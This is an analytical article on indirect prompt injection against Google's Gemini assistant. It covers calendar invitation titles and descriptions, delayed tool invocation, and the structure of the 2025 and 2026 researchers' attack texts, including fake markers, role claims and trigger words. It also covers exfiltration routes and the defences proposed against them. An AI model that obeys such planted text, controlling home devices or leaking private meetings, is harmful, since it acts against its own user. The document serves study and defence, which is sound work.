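# Prompt injection through calendar invitations, logs, search history and notifications in Google Gemini

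## How text from outsiders reaches an AI assistant

Indirect prompt injection is an attack in which a language model follows instructions that someone else has hidden in material it reads for the user. The material can be an email, a web page or a calendar entry, and the attacker doesn't need access to the user's account to write it. The attack matters most for AI assistants because they read a user's private information and can also take actions, such as sending a message, deleting a meeting or switching on a boiler.

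Google uses the name Gemini for both a family of language models and the assistant that runs on them. Between February 2025 and June 2026, security researchers showed that outsiders could feed text to Gemini through calendar invitations, cloud logs, search history and phone notifications, which few testers had examined. Google has mitigated all the flaws they described. The underlying weakness comes from the way language models take in text and is common to current assistants of this kind.

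### One stream of text

A language model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, predicting each from all the text before it, which is called the context. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct prompt injections, divides an assistant's context into a system prompt from the developer, the user's message, and data such as retrieved documents, tool outputs and stored memories. The developer wants the model to obey the system prompt and the user, and to use the data only as information. But the software joins everything into a single sequence before the model processes it, and any token in that sequence can influence what the model does next.

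Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, in which an outsider types a database command into, say, a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with a parameterised query, which fixes in advance which part is the command and which part is only a value, so the database never executes the value, whatever it contains. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C calls the comparison dangerous because a language model has no such division to enforce. The post gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter supplied the CV as data, but the model receives the recruiter's instructions and the CV as a single text to continue.

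Developers add labels to the sequence to show, for example, where the user's turn begins or where a tool's output ends, and they train models to give tool output no authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how far models rely on those labels. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each label and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from the model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. They then applied the classifier to text written in the style of a user's message. When the text was correctly labelled, the classifier gave a 99.7% probability that one model was treating it as a user's. When the same kind of text was labelled as tool output, the probability fell only to 87.6%. It should have fallen to about zero if the label determined how the model treated the text.

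Attacks succeed more often when this confusion is greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, Ye and colleagues recorded a success rate of 2% where the classifier measured the least confusion and 70% where it measured the most. This is a correlation, but they also tested the effect of style more directly on a different attack. Removing the imitative style from the attack text while keeping its argument cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. The model gives text that sounds like an instruction from the right person much of that person's authority.

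Models that were better at following instructions were in some cases easier to attack, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Google DeepMind's account of testing Gemini (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Training on examples of attacks helped, but the team did not expect training alone to solve the problem fully. Damianakis and Psounis describe broad agreement in the field that developers can contain prompt injection but cannot, in practice, eliminate it.

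### From attacking one's own chatbot to attacking someone else's

The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) recount in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the attacker was then normally the user, who typed something like a request to ignore earlier instructions. This attacker could embarrass a company through its chatbot but had no obvious way to reach another user.

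Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of "indirect prompt injection", and its name, in *Not what you've signed up for*. When an application fetches outside material to answer a question, an attacker can leave instructions where the application is likely to find them, making the user the victim. The team tried this on a mock assistant built with GPT-4 and on Microsoft's Bing Chat, whose browser sidebar could read the page the user had open. Text on the page that was invisible to human visitors was enough to steer the chatbot. In one mock-up, an incoming email made the assistant look through the user's address book and forward the same message, so the attack could spread from inbox to inbox. The team also noticed that instructions Bing Chat's filters blocked when a user typed them got through when they arrived in retrieved text.

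Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. Jailbreaking aims to make a model produce something its developer trained it to refuse, whereas an injected instruction can be harmless in itself. A user might reasonably ask an assistant to "delete the next meeting", and the request is a problem only when an outsider wrote it. Shi and colleagues therefore argue that ordinary safety tests, which look for offensive or forbidden output, cannot establish whether an assistant is secure, since a model could pass them all and still carry out a stranger's instructions.

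### One harmless request, step by step

Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, describe the Gemini assistant as a hierarchy. The orchestrator, the main model, is at the top. It talks to the user, plans tasks and calls on specialised agents, including those for Gmail, Google Calendar, Google Drive and Google Home. Each agent has tools, which are functions it can call, such as listing events or turning on a light. The assistant's short-term memory is the current conversation, and its longer-term memory includes facts the user has asked it to save.

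"What's on my calendar today?" is among the sample requests in Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps*, a help page for users. Answering it takes roughly these steps:

1. The software assembles the context: the system prompt, a description of what the assistant can call on, the conversation so far, any saved facts and the new question.
2. The orchestrator works out that it needs the calendar and starts the calendar agent.
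3. The agent writes a structured request containing the name of a function that lists events and today's date. The model does not run the function. The surrounding software does.
4. Google Calendar returns the day's events, including the titles of meetings that other people set up.
5. The software places this result in the agent's context, and the agent passes its output up to the orchestrator.
6. The orchestrator writes a reply from everything now in front of it, and the user learns about a dentist at ten and a budget meeting at two.

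The details of the function call come from Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API*, a guide for programmers who build on the same models. The consumer app may differ in places, but the general order of the steps is what matters here. Even though the user has asked a safe question, a stranger's words may be on their way into the context by the fourth step. They can stay there, because the conversation serves as the assistant's short-term memory and later turns build on it.

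Google's design partly separates the agents. Only the orchestrator can start an agent, and Nassi and colleagues note that each agent's context is private, so the home agent has no access to what the calendar agent retrieved. However, the calendar agent's output reaches the orchestrator, which can call every other agent. These agents have a wide range of functions. Google tells users that Gemini can summarise their email, make calls, send messages, manage smart-home devices and change settings on an Android phone. Google also says Gemini can create, reschedule and cancel calendar events but cannot invite people to them, which limits an attacker as much as a user.

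### Four parts of a usable flaw

To describe any of these attacks, it is enough to say who can write to the field that the assistant reads, what triggers the reading, what the model can do once the text is in its context, and how the attack takes effect outside the conversation, whether through stolen data or an action.

An example from Shi and colleagues shows the parts working together. A user regularly asks Gemini to summarise and categorise unread email. An attacker sends that user a message containing attack text, meaning the instructions that the attacker wants the model to follow. Gemini fetches the recent mail, and the attacker's message arrives in the context together with the private ones. In the paper's notation, the model *M* then produces

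*y* = *M*(combine(*x*_user, *d*_priv, *x*_adv)),

where *x*_user is the user's request, *d*_priv the private data and *x*_adv the attack text. The attack succeeds if the output *y* contains a call to a tool that sends *d*_priv to the attacker. The attacker cannot see the private data beforehand and may not know the exact request, so the attack text has to work across many possible values of both.

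| Part | In the email example | A change that breaks the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Who can write | Anyone who knows the user's address | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders |
| Trigger | The user asks for a summary of unread mail | Neither the user nor any automatic process has the assistant read the message |
| What the model can do | Read the other messages and call the email tool | The assistant has no access to private mail or other sensitive systems |
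| Exit | A new email to the attacker | The assistant sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after the user approves the draft |

Three of these repairs come from Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), which uses a similar email assistant as an example. Under Meta's rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it can access private data or sensitive systems, and it can change something or communicate externally. The rule builds in part on Willison's *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which named private data, untrusted content and external communication as the combination that allows data theft. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reduces the scheme further to a "source" through which an attacker can influence the system and a "sink" where a capability becomes dangerous.

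None of these schemes treats the trigger as a separate category, but for Gemini it deserves to be one. Text in a calendar entry does nothing until something makes the assistant read it. Nassi and colleagues account for this in their risk scores. On a scale from 0 to 3, an attack that needs no action from the user scores 3, one that depends on a frequent request such as "show my next meetings" scores 2, and one that depends on a rarer request, such as listing recent documents, scores 1. People check their calendars several times a day, so an attacker who plants text there rarely has to wait long.

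An attack needs all four parts at once. An attacker cannot place text in a field that only the user can edit, and text that the assistant never reads has no effect. If the model reads the text but cannot reach useful data or tools, the attacker can steal or change little. If every exit is shut, stolen information goes no further than the user's own screen. The attack can still do some harm in that last case, because the reply is itself a kind of exit. Meta warns that an agent that satisfies the company's rule may still pass on misinformation planted by an attacker.

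Willison lists over a dozen products with flaws of this kind and observes that the vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking the route by which data got out. This fix is quick and it works, but it leaves the other three parts in place, so anyone who later finds another route out can still get in the same way.

Even with all four parts in place, an attack can fail because the model may ignore the attack text. OpenAI says that most attempts it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses, though a 2025 email attack reported by researchers worked half the time in tests. Brodt and colleagues say that refusal training protects against requests that look harmful, so when the attack text asks for something the assistant would do for any user, getting that text into the context may be enough. Google's layered defences add obstacles at several of these points.

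### Outside content and apparent records

An ingestion surface is a kind of data that an assistant reads, and an ingestion path is the full route from an outsider's writing to the model's context. People already distrust some surfaces, such as web pages, shared documents and emails, because the content comes from other people. Attackers use these surfaces. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 injections. In October 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

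Outsiders can also put text into calendars, logs, search histories and notifications, even though these look like the user's own records. Anyone with the right address can send a meeting invitation and choose its title. A web server's log contains text that visitors' software supplies about itself. A malicious website can add to a visitor's search history by making the browser run searches the visitor never intended. A phone notification may quote a message from anyone who has the number.

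*The Trifecta* (2025), a report by the security company Tenable on flaws it found in Gemini, argues that logs and search history are less visible than a malicious web page, harder to monitor and require almost no deception of the victim. The first two claims are Tenable's judgement, since it offers no measurement of how hard the flaws are to detect. The third is easier to accept, because an attacker who hides instructions on a web page still has to get the victim to ask an assistant about that page, whereas people already ask about their own schedules and servers.

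In the vendor documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise, tool outputs, web pages, uploaded files and automatically stored memories have no authority. A calendar title reaches the model as a tool output, so it deserves no more trust than a stranger's website. But users have little reason to think of it that way, and a tester listing outside sources can easily leave it off.

Automated testing may not cover text that reaches the assistant through fields such as calendar titles. An endpoint scanner sends many test prompts to a model or application interface and scores the replies. It tests one of these fields only if someone first puts test text there and then makes the assistant read it.

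## Instructions in calendar event titles: the 2025 study of Gemini

In February 2025, Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach reported to Google that a meeting invitation was enough to make Gemini act against its user's interests. They had studied the Gemini web app, the Gemini mobile app and Google Assistant, which also runs on Gemini. Their paper, *Invitation Is All You Need!*, analyses 14 threats, and most of the attacks they carried out began with the title of a calendar event. WIRED's *Hackers Hijacked Google’s Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite* (2025) describes how the attacks turned off the lights, rolled up the shutters and turned on the boiler in a Tel Aviv flat.

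The researchers use the word "promptware" for prompts built to behave like malware. They call their own variant "targeted" because the attacker picks the victim and the effect before sending anything. They assume an attacker who knows the victim's email address, can send an invitation and has no special training in attacking machine-learning systems. To attack more people, the attacker only has to send more invitations.

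### Which invitations reach the calendar

The event first has to get onto the victim's calendar. Whether this takes any help from the victim depends on a setting with three options, which Google's *Manage invitations in Calendar* explains:

- "From everyone": Calendar adds every invitation that someone sends directly to the user's address.
- "Only if the sender is known": Calendar adds an invitation if the sender is in the user's contacts, belongs to the same organisation or has interacted with the user before. Other invitations arrive only by email.
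- "When I respond to the invitation in email": Calendar adds the event after the user has responded.

Under the first option, a stranger who knows the user's email address can add text to the calendar without the user's help. The second option prevents strangers from doing this but still allows colleagues, relatives and past correspondents to do it. Nassi and colleagues point out that this group includes some people with a motive, such as a boss or spouse who wants to know where the user is. They add that Google warns users the second option may reveal to senders that they are not in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it.

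The researchers assumed that most people keep the default setting, but the default at the time is unclear. Andy Wen, a senior director of security product management for Google Workspace, told WIRED that the researchers had changed the default settings for who could add invitations to a calendar. The researchers replied that they had also demonstrated some of the attacks through email subjects and document titles. Their reply answers only part of Wen's objection, because the smart-home attacks in the paper all came through the calendar.

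The evidence about the default is mixed. Google's *Prevent spam by adding invitations from known senders only to your calendar* (2022) announced the known-senders option in July 2022, and Chrome Unboxed, a site that covers Google products, reported that the default would still be to show everyone's invitations. Brown University also used "From everyone" until March 2026, when it switched to known senders because of a rise in phishing through calendars, according to Grossi's *Google Calendaring with Outside Collaborators* (2026). But organisations can choose their own default, as Google's *Automatically add events to calendars* explains, so Brown's old setting is weak evidence of the default for a personal account in early 2025.

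More recent pages give conflicting defaults. The scheduling company Calendly tells customers in *How to allow Google Calendar invitations from unknown senders*, updated in September 2026, that Google Calendar by default adds events only from people the user has dealt with before. Note's *New admin controls for adding invitations to Google Calendar*, a summary of an August 2026 change by Google, lists "From everyone" as the starting value of a new control for administrators. Google may have different defaults for different accounts, or may have changed them between 2022 and 2026. If the default for personal accounts was already the stricter one in early 2025, the attack on strangers worked only on victims who had loosened their settings. The attack by an acquaintance worked under either default.

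A strict calendar setting may also just move the text from the calendar to email. When Calendar does not add an event, the user still gets an invitation email, and Nassi and colleagues made Gemini follow instructions in email subject lines. They did not test invitation emails, but a user who asks Gemini about new mail could bring an invitation's title into the context.

### How a title reached Gemini's other agents

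Once the event was on the calendar, the attacker had to wait for the user to ask a question such as "What are my next events?" The calendar agent would then pass the attacker's event title to the orchestrator along with the other events.

Google's separation of the agents had some effect. SafeBreach's *Gemini’s Secret Affair* (2026), which looks back at the 2025 work, reports that Google's protections prevented planted text from immediately activating an unrelated agent. If an event title contained an instruction to open the windows immediately, Gemini would not start the home agent.

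The researchers got round this with delayed tool invocation, a technique in which the attack text asks the model to act only after the user's next message. The independent researcher Johann Rehberger had demonstrated it against Gemini in February 2024 and again in February 2025, according to WIRED. In the smart-home attacks it worked like this:

1. The user asks Gemini about the week's events.
2. The calendar agent returns the list, and the attacker's title enters the orchestrator's context.
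3. Gemini gives its answer. The home devices have not yet done anything.
4. The user types "thanks".
5. The orchestrator works out its next step from the whole conversation, including the title, and starts the home agent.

No agent broke the isolation rules. The calendar agent never received the home agent's context or called the home agent. The orchestrator made that call, as the design allowed, in a turn that the user had begun. The weak point was the calendar agent's intended output, the event titles, which can contain any text. Google could not simply withhold them from the orchestrator, because the user had asked to hear them.

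Because of the delay, the user has to ask about events and then give the right reply before the attack runs. The smart-home attacks could be triggered by several common words of thanks or agreement, and the attack that deleted a calendar event by almost any English word. In a Zoom attack that WIRED describes, the trigger was the user's "no" when Gemini asked whether it could do anything else. People often end conversations with assistants in these ways, so requiring a reply added little difficulty for the attacker.

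### What the researchers had to know about Gemini

The attack texts were in what Cohen described to WIRED as "plain English", and most were only a few sentences long. The researchers said that prompt injection needs no technical knowledge. That is fair for someone copying a finished attack text, but writing one that worked on Gemini required knowing several things about the product.

The researchers used the same structure for most of the titles. They began with markers imitating the end of Calendar's list of events, followed by a label announcing instructions. They then addressed Gemini by name and claimed that the user had asked it to take on a new role. Next, they specified the action and the word or phrase from the user that should trigger it. They ended with a marker suggesting that the user's own message came next. In the attacks through Gmail, the opening markers imitated the end of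 an email subject instead.

Some of the titles also contained the name of an internal function, written as a function call. One such function passed a spoken-style command to Google Home, and another opened a web address on an Android phone. Nassi and colleagues do not explain how they learned these names, and they did not remove parts of a title one at a time to see which were necessary. In later experiments by Ye and colleagues, text in the style of a user's message gained some of a user's authority. This suggests that the false markers and the claim about the user's wishes helped, though Nassi and colleagues did not measure their effect on Gemini.

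The effect of a planted title also depended on the device the victim used when asking about the day's meetings. An attack that launches another app works only on Android, because it relies on the permissions that the operating system gives the assistant. An agent called Utilities handled this and could open apps and web addresses from the Gemini app for Android and from Google Assistant. The researchers controlled home devices through the mobile app and deleted calendar events through the web app.

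Finally, the attacker could hide the title from the victim. Tom's Guide's *Google Calendar bug uses Gemini to take over smart home devices* reports that the events display showed five events and put the rest behind a "Show more" button, but Gemini read all of them. An attacker could therefore send six invitations and put the attack text only in the last. Daily Security Review's *Google Calendar Invites Let Researchers Hijack Gemini in Stealthy Prompt-Injection Attack* attributes this observation to SafeBreach. The method depends on the victim not opening the full list, which would show an odd and very long title. Six unexpected invitations might also attract attention.

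The security company Miggo later found that attackers could also inject instructions through an event's description, as SecurityWeek reported in *Weaponized Invite Enabled Calendar Data Theft via Google Gemini*.

### Five classes of threat

Nassi and colleagues sort the 14 threats by how far the planted text's effects reach. The text can change what Gemini says in one conversation, persist in memory, misuse the agent that read it, bring in another agent, or open an app outside Gemini. The paper's descriptions show that the researchers carried out 11 of the threats, although the paper presents all 14 as demonstrated.

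| Class | What happens | Carried out in the study | Argued, or taken from earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term context poisoning | The planted text changes Gemini's replies in the current conversation | Abusive message; promotional link | Phishing |
| Long-term memory poisoning | Gemini saves the attacker's text and uses it in later conversations | None | Disinformation |
| Tool misuse | The calendar agent misuses its own tools | Deleting and adding events | None |
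| Automatic agent invocation | A different agent acts on the planted text | Opening windows, starting the boiler, switching lights | None |
| Automatic app invocation | Gemini opens another app on the phone | Downloading a file, locating the user, starting a Zoom video, sending out meeting titles, sending out email subjects | A self-spreading worm |

The short-term attacks needed only the tool that read the calendar. In one, Google Assistant read out a false medical result followed by abuse. In another, Gemini responded to the user's thanks by recommending an investment in a Kickstarter project and linking to it. The researchers argue that an attacker could replace this link with one to a fake login page, and that people would trust the link more from Google's assistant than from an unexpected email. This is plausible, but the study did not test whether people would visit such a page or enter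 a password.

The attacks on the phone had more serious effects. Opening a web address was enough to start a download, and it revealed the phone's IP address, from which the attacker could estimate the user's neighbourhood or town. Opening a Zoom link put the user on video in the attacker's meeting.

Stealing calendar data took two invitations. One made Gemini put the day's event titles into a web address in its reply, and the other made it open that address when the user said thanks. The attacker's server then recorded the address, which in the paper's example contained the titles of six meetings. The email version worked similarly, and the address in its example contained the subject of one email. A subject line can be sensitive, but the phrase "exfiltration of a user's emails" in the paper's list of threats might suggest much more, and the researchers did not show that they could extract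 the body of a message.

For memory poisoning, Nassi, Cohen and Yair relied on Rehberger's earlier demonstration against the Gemini web app. They credit him on the study's website and explain that they included this class of attack for completeness. Their own method did not extend to it. SafeBreach later reported that delayed invocation had failed to make Gemini save anything to its long-term memory or schedule a recurring action, and guessed that Google checked those features more strictly.

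The worm is an extrapolation from the email attack. It would collect addresses from a victim's mail, send them to the attacker's server and then send those contacts new emails containing the same attack text. Nassi and colleagues showed that the email attack could leak an email's subject through the browser. They did not show Gemini extracting a list of contacts or a second account becoming infected. An abstract for their conference talk nevertheless lists the worm among their demonstrations and gives a total of 15 exploitations, compared with 14 in the paper.

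For the other 11 threats the evidence is good but narrow. The researchers attacked Google's live products, using only their own accounts, and published videos of the results. A video proves that an attack worked at least once under the conditions shown. The paper gives no success rates, so readers can't tell whether Gemini followed a given title nearly every time or only occasionally. The published text labelled as turning on the lights is mistakenly a copy of the one that opens the window.

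### How they scored the risk

Nassi and colleagues adapted their method from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. They score each threat for impact and likelihood, then use a matrix to combine the two scores into a risk level.

The impact score is the worst of four ratings, which cover money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Opening a window, for example, is a minor operational problem because the user can close it again. The researchers rate it severe for safety because a burglar could climb in, and critical for privacy because someone could photograph the user at home, so its overall impact is critical. WIRED instead describes shutters rolling up in front of the windows, which would expose the residents to view but not necessarily let a burglar in. The overall impact would still be critical because of the privacy rating.

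The likelihood score is the average of six factors, each scored from 0 to 3, where a higher number means an easier attack. The researchers gave nearly every threat the same six values. They also estimated what the values would be if Google adopted their proposed fixes.

| Factor | At the time of the study | With the proposed repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of graphics processors) |
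| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (a doctorate-level AI specialist) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the victim's email address) | 0 (how the assistant works inside) |
| Preparation time | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a frequent request) | 2 (a frequent request) |
| Average | 2.5 | 1.17 |

For the attacks as they stood, the calculation is

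(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 15 / 6 = 2.5.

The method labels any score of 2.4 or above "very likely". A very likely threat has a critical risk if its impact is critical, a very high risk if its impact is severe, and a high risk if its impact is moderate. Phishing is the only threat that doesn't have the common score, because the victim has to type in information. Its user-interaction value is therefore 0 and its average is about 2.17, which counts as "likely".

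The value for knowledge looks too high. It reflects the attacker's need for the victim's email address but not for the markers, function names and differences between apps that the researchers used. The method assigns a 0 when an attacker needs to know how the assistant is implemented. If knowledge scores 0, the usual average falls to 13/6, or about 2.17, and the likelihood drops from "very likely" to "likely". If finding those details also took up to a month, preparation time would fall to 1 and the average to about 1.83, still just above the 1.8 needed for "likely".

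With these changes, no threat would still have a critical risk, but every threat that the researchers rated high or worse would remain at least high. The lower values also apply only to the first attacker. Once someone has published the markers and function names, others can reuse them until Google changes something, so a knowledge score of 2 may then be reasonable.

A more serious omission is that none of the six factors covers whether the invitation reaches the calendar. A stranger's attack gets the same score whether the user's calendar is set to accept invitations from everyone or only from known senders.

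### The 73% figure

The paper's abstract puts 73% of the threats at high to critical risk, and Nassi and colleagues repeated the figure in the abstract of their talk. The list in the paper's text gives a slightly different result:

- Critical: video streaming, opening windows, theft of emails and the worm.
- Very high: theft of meeting information and phishing.
- High: abusive content, starting the boiler, switching on lights and locating the user.
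- Medium: promotional messages, deleting events and downloading a file.
- Low: disinformation.

The first three groups contain 10 of the 14 threats, or 71%. The researchers most likely counted video streaming twice. They demonstrated it through both Calendar and Gmail, and their summary table gives it two rows. Counting it twice gives 11 of 15, or 73%, and would also explain why the talk abstract mentions 15 exploitations.

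Counting only the attacks that the researchers carried out gives 8 out of 11, which is also 73%, so the figure is about right on any of these counts. It is a share of the threats that the researchers chose to list and does not measure how likely an attack is. Dividing the list differently could have changed the figure. For example, windows, boiler and lights count as three threats, although all three use the same agent in much the same way.

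The rating for disinformation is also slightly inconsistent. In the text, the researchers describe its impact as minor. A very likely threat with minor impact is a medium risk in their matrix, but they list the risk as low. Correcting this would not change the 73%.

### Would the proposed repairs have worked?

The second column of scores assumes that Google combines five measures:

- Context isolation: agents share only their output with the orchestrator.
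- Chaining prevention: only the orchestrator can start agents, and the user has to approve any further tool call within a single round of processing.
- Input and output validation: fixed rules look for offensive words or for the sign that calls an agent by name.
- Control-flow integrity: after Gemini has read outside data, it cannot start another agent or save a memory without the user's approval.
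- A/B testing: the software handles the request once with the outside data and once without it, and asks the user to confirm if the outcomes differ.

Nassi and colleagues reason that getting past all of these would take a specialist with a cluster of graphics processors, detailed knowledge of the defences and several months. This gives

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7 / 6 ≈ 1.17,

which the method labels "unlikely". Every threat then falls to medium risk or below, with six at medium, four at low and four at very low.

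Scores of 1.2 or higher count as "moderately likely", so one more point on any factor would raise the average to 1.33 and change the label. Video streaming, opening windows, both kinds of data theft and the worm would then go from medium to high risk. This would happen if an attacker needed only one good graphics processor instead of a cluster.

The assumed values are also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. The researchers set out to refute the belief that attacks on AI products require rare expertise, expensive hardware and inside knowledge. Yet they assume that attacking a defended assistant would require all three, and they did not build the defences or try to break them. They may be right that a defended system is much harder to attack, but they based the drop from 2.5 to 1.17 on their own judgement of the difficulty, without measurements.

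Two of the five measures, context isolation and chaining prevention, overlap with protections that Gemini already had, and delayed invocation succeeded despite them. The additional limit on tool calls within one round of processing might not help either, because the delay makes Gemini read the instruction in one round and act on it in another. Control-flow integrity looks more promising, if the software keeps a record across turns that outside text has entered the conversation. If that record were cleared when the user said thanks, the same attack could work again.

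The deletion of calendar events shows the problem most clearly. The researchers counter this class of threat with chaining prevention alone, yet give it the same residual score as the classes protected by all five measures. In their demonstration, Gemini listed the events in response to one message and deleted an event in response to the next. A rule that requires approval only when an agent uses several tools in one round could miss this.

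SafeBreach reports that Google blocked both the chaining of tools and delayed invocation after the study. SafeBreach says it then found a way past the new defences by trial and error, using phone notifications, and reported it to Google on 17 August 2025. Google's defences differed from the five in the paper, so this does not disprove the residual score, but it suggests that an attacker may not need a cluster of processors.

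The security writer Bruce Schneier praised the research but doubted that defences of this kind could solve the problem. He argues in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Assistants* (2025) that there are infinitely many possible prompt injections and no way to block them as a class. If he is right, the residual score may hold for attacks a defender has anticipated but be a poor guide to new ones. Requiring the user's approval before a window opens avoids part of this difficulty because it does not depend on recognising the attack text, though the user must still understand what they are approving.

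### Google's response

The researchers sent Google their report and videos on 22 February 2025 through its bug bounty programme, which rewards people for reporting flaws. Google asked for 90 days to develop and release fixes, and the two sides met by video on 6 March. The 90 days would have ended on 23 May, but publication came later. On 26 June Google asked the researchers to include its statement in the paper. On 6 August, Android Authority's *Poisoned calendar invite shows just how easily Gemini can be tricked* (2025) reported that Google had fixed the specific flaws. The findings appeared at the Black Hat security conference that week, and Nassi and colleagues presented them at DEF CON, another security conference, on 10 August.

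Google says in its statement that its three main changes were to require users to confirm more of the sensitive actions, improve its handling of suspicious web addresses and deploy content classifiers, separate models that look for malicious instructions. Google had described these among its layered defences in June, and the researchers note that the defences were either ineffective or not yet in place when they ran their attacks. Google also reran the original attack texts with many variations and judged its defences robust. It published no figures from these tests, so outsiders cannot tell how different the variations were or whether any succeeded.

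Wen told WIRED that the research had "accelerated" the introduction of defences against prompt injection and that no malicious hackers had exploited the flaws. Wen also called real-world prompt injection attacks "exceedingly rare". Rehberger thought the attacks might take a hacker some effort, but considered them a serious warning about assistants that can act in people's homes.

In its statement, Google calls the techniques in the paper "theoretical", and in a longer version it also applies the word to the scenarios of tool misuse, data theft and device control. The word fits the worm and the phishing attack, which the researchers only argued were possible, but not the boiler, the shutters or the Zoom call, which they recorded on Google's own products. Google may have meant that no real user had been harmed, though in the longer statement it also thanks the researchers for helping it to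 "spot and shut down a novel prompt injection attack".

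## Instructions in calendar event descriptions: the January 2026 disclosure

Attackers could still exploit Gemini through calendar invitations after Google's repairs following the 2025 study. In January 2026, Miggo Security, a company that sells protection for running applications, published another attack that began with a meeting invitation. The attack text was in the event's description instead of its title, and information leaked when Gemini created a new event on the victim's calendar. Google confirmed the flaw and has mitigated it.

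### One question and one answer

Gemini reads the titles, times, attendees and descriptions of events to answer questions about a schedule. Miggo's researchers reasoned that anyone who controlled a description could use it to give Gemini instructions, and they tested this by sending an invitation to a target user.

The researchers wrote the description as though the user were speaking. After any question about the calendar, Gemini was to help with a chore that the user supposedly always did by hand. This meant summarising all the meetings on a particular Saturday, creating a new event called "free" and putting the summary in its description. The text also included the reply that Gemini should then give.

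The instructions had no effect until the user asked Gemini a routine question, such as whether they were free on Saturday. Gemini then loaded the relevant events, including the attacker's, and followed the instructions. It wrote a full summary of the user's meetings, including private ones, into a new calendar event. The user saw only a reply saying that the time was free, so they had little reason to look further unless they remembered having a meeting then or noticed the new event.

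Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, told The Hacker News (2026) that the attack worked "without any direct user interaction". The user didn't have to click a link, but did have to ask Gemini about the calendar. That would score 2 rather than 3 for user interaction on the scale Nassi and colleagues used.

The smart-home attacks of 2025 also needed a second message to get past the barrier between unrelated agents, but Miggo describes no such message. Miggo's injected instructions involved only calendar functions, and Gemini was already using the calendar to answer the question, so the barrier probably did not apply. Miggo does not report a success rate or the version of the Gemini app it tested.

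### Who could read the new event

The attacker needed access to the new event to read the summary. Miggo says the attacker could see the event in "many enterprise calendar configurations", but does not name them or say how common they are. SiliconANGLE's *Indirect prompt injection in Google Gemini enabled unauthorized access to meeting data* (2026) uses "some" instead of "many".

Google's own rules narrow the possibilities. A user can share a calendar at several levels and can also set the visibility of each event. The attack text specified a title and a description for the new event but no visibility, so the event presumably had the default setting. Google's *Change the visibility of events or tasks on your calendar* implies the following for someone trying to read it:

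| Attacker's access to the victim's calendar | Ordinary meeting | Meeting marked private | New event containing the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Free/busy only | "Busy" | "Busy" | "Busy" |
| All event details | Readable | "Busy" | Readable |
| Can make changes | Readable | Readable | Readable |

Under these rules, the attack helps only a person who can see event details but not private meetings. Someone with less access cannot read the summary, and someone who can edit the calendar could read the private meetings anyway. Gemini in effect copies text from an event with a strict visibility setting into one with a looser setting. The summary might also reveal the guest lists of some ordinary meetings, because Google lets organisers hide a guest list from people who can see the other details.

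The most likely attacker is therefore a colleague. Google lets an administrator choose what employees' calendars show to the rest of the organisation by default, and one option shares all information except events that users make private. A colleague also counts as a known sender, so the stricter invitation setting would not have kept the attacker's event off the calendar.

An attacker outside the organisation would find it harder to see the new event. Administrators can limit external sharing to free/busy information, and users cannot exceed that limit. Even where the organisation allows more, the user must have shared the calendar. If the calendar were fully public, there would be little to steal, since Google warns that people can find all the details on it whatever the visibility settings. Google also now says that Gemini cannot invite people. If that limit applied at the time, the attacker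 could not have had Gemini add them to the new event as a guest.

These conditions are easy to miss in the press coverage. Android Authority's *This Gemini Calendar trick turns a simple invite into a privacy nightmare* (2026) says that the new event becomes visible to the attacker, but does not mention sharing settings. If someone shared their calendar with nobody, the attack would have left them with an unwanted event and possibly a wrong answer from Gemini about their Saturday, but it would not have leaked anything to the attacker.

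Android Authority also mentions that Google had just allowed Gemini to work across a user's secondary calendars as well as the main one, which could make the attack more useful. If Gemini summarised a calendar hidden from the attacker and wrote the result to one the attacker could see, details of even ordinary meetings would leak. Miggo did not report testing this.

### An exit without a link

In 2025 Nassi and colleagues stole meeting titles through a web address. According to Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025), Gemini guards against this kind of theft by removing suspicious links from its replies and by not displaying images from external addresses, because loading them can send data out.

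Neither measure applies to Miggo's attack, which used no external address. The data moved from one part of Google Calendar to another, and the attacker read it with access that the victim or the victim's employer had already granted. A company watching its network for traffic to unfamiliar servers would have seen none. The attacker would not have needed to keep checking the calendar, because Google lets people with access to event details subscribe to email alerts about new events.

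The security company Praetorian found a similar way to extract data from a different assistant. The assistant's developers had restricted its chat to fixed replies, apparently to keep it from revealing anything sensitive there, but it could still fill in forms. The researchers had it write its system prompt into the form fields. According to Praetorian, as quoted by The Hacker News, data may leak through any field, log, database entry or file that a model can write to. Praetorian's attacker was the assistant's user and could see the form directly, whereas Miggo's attacker needed access to someone else's calendar.

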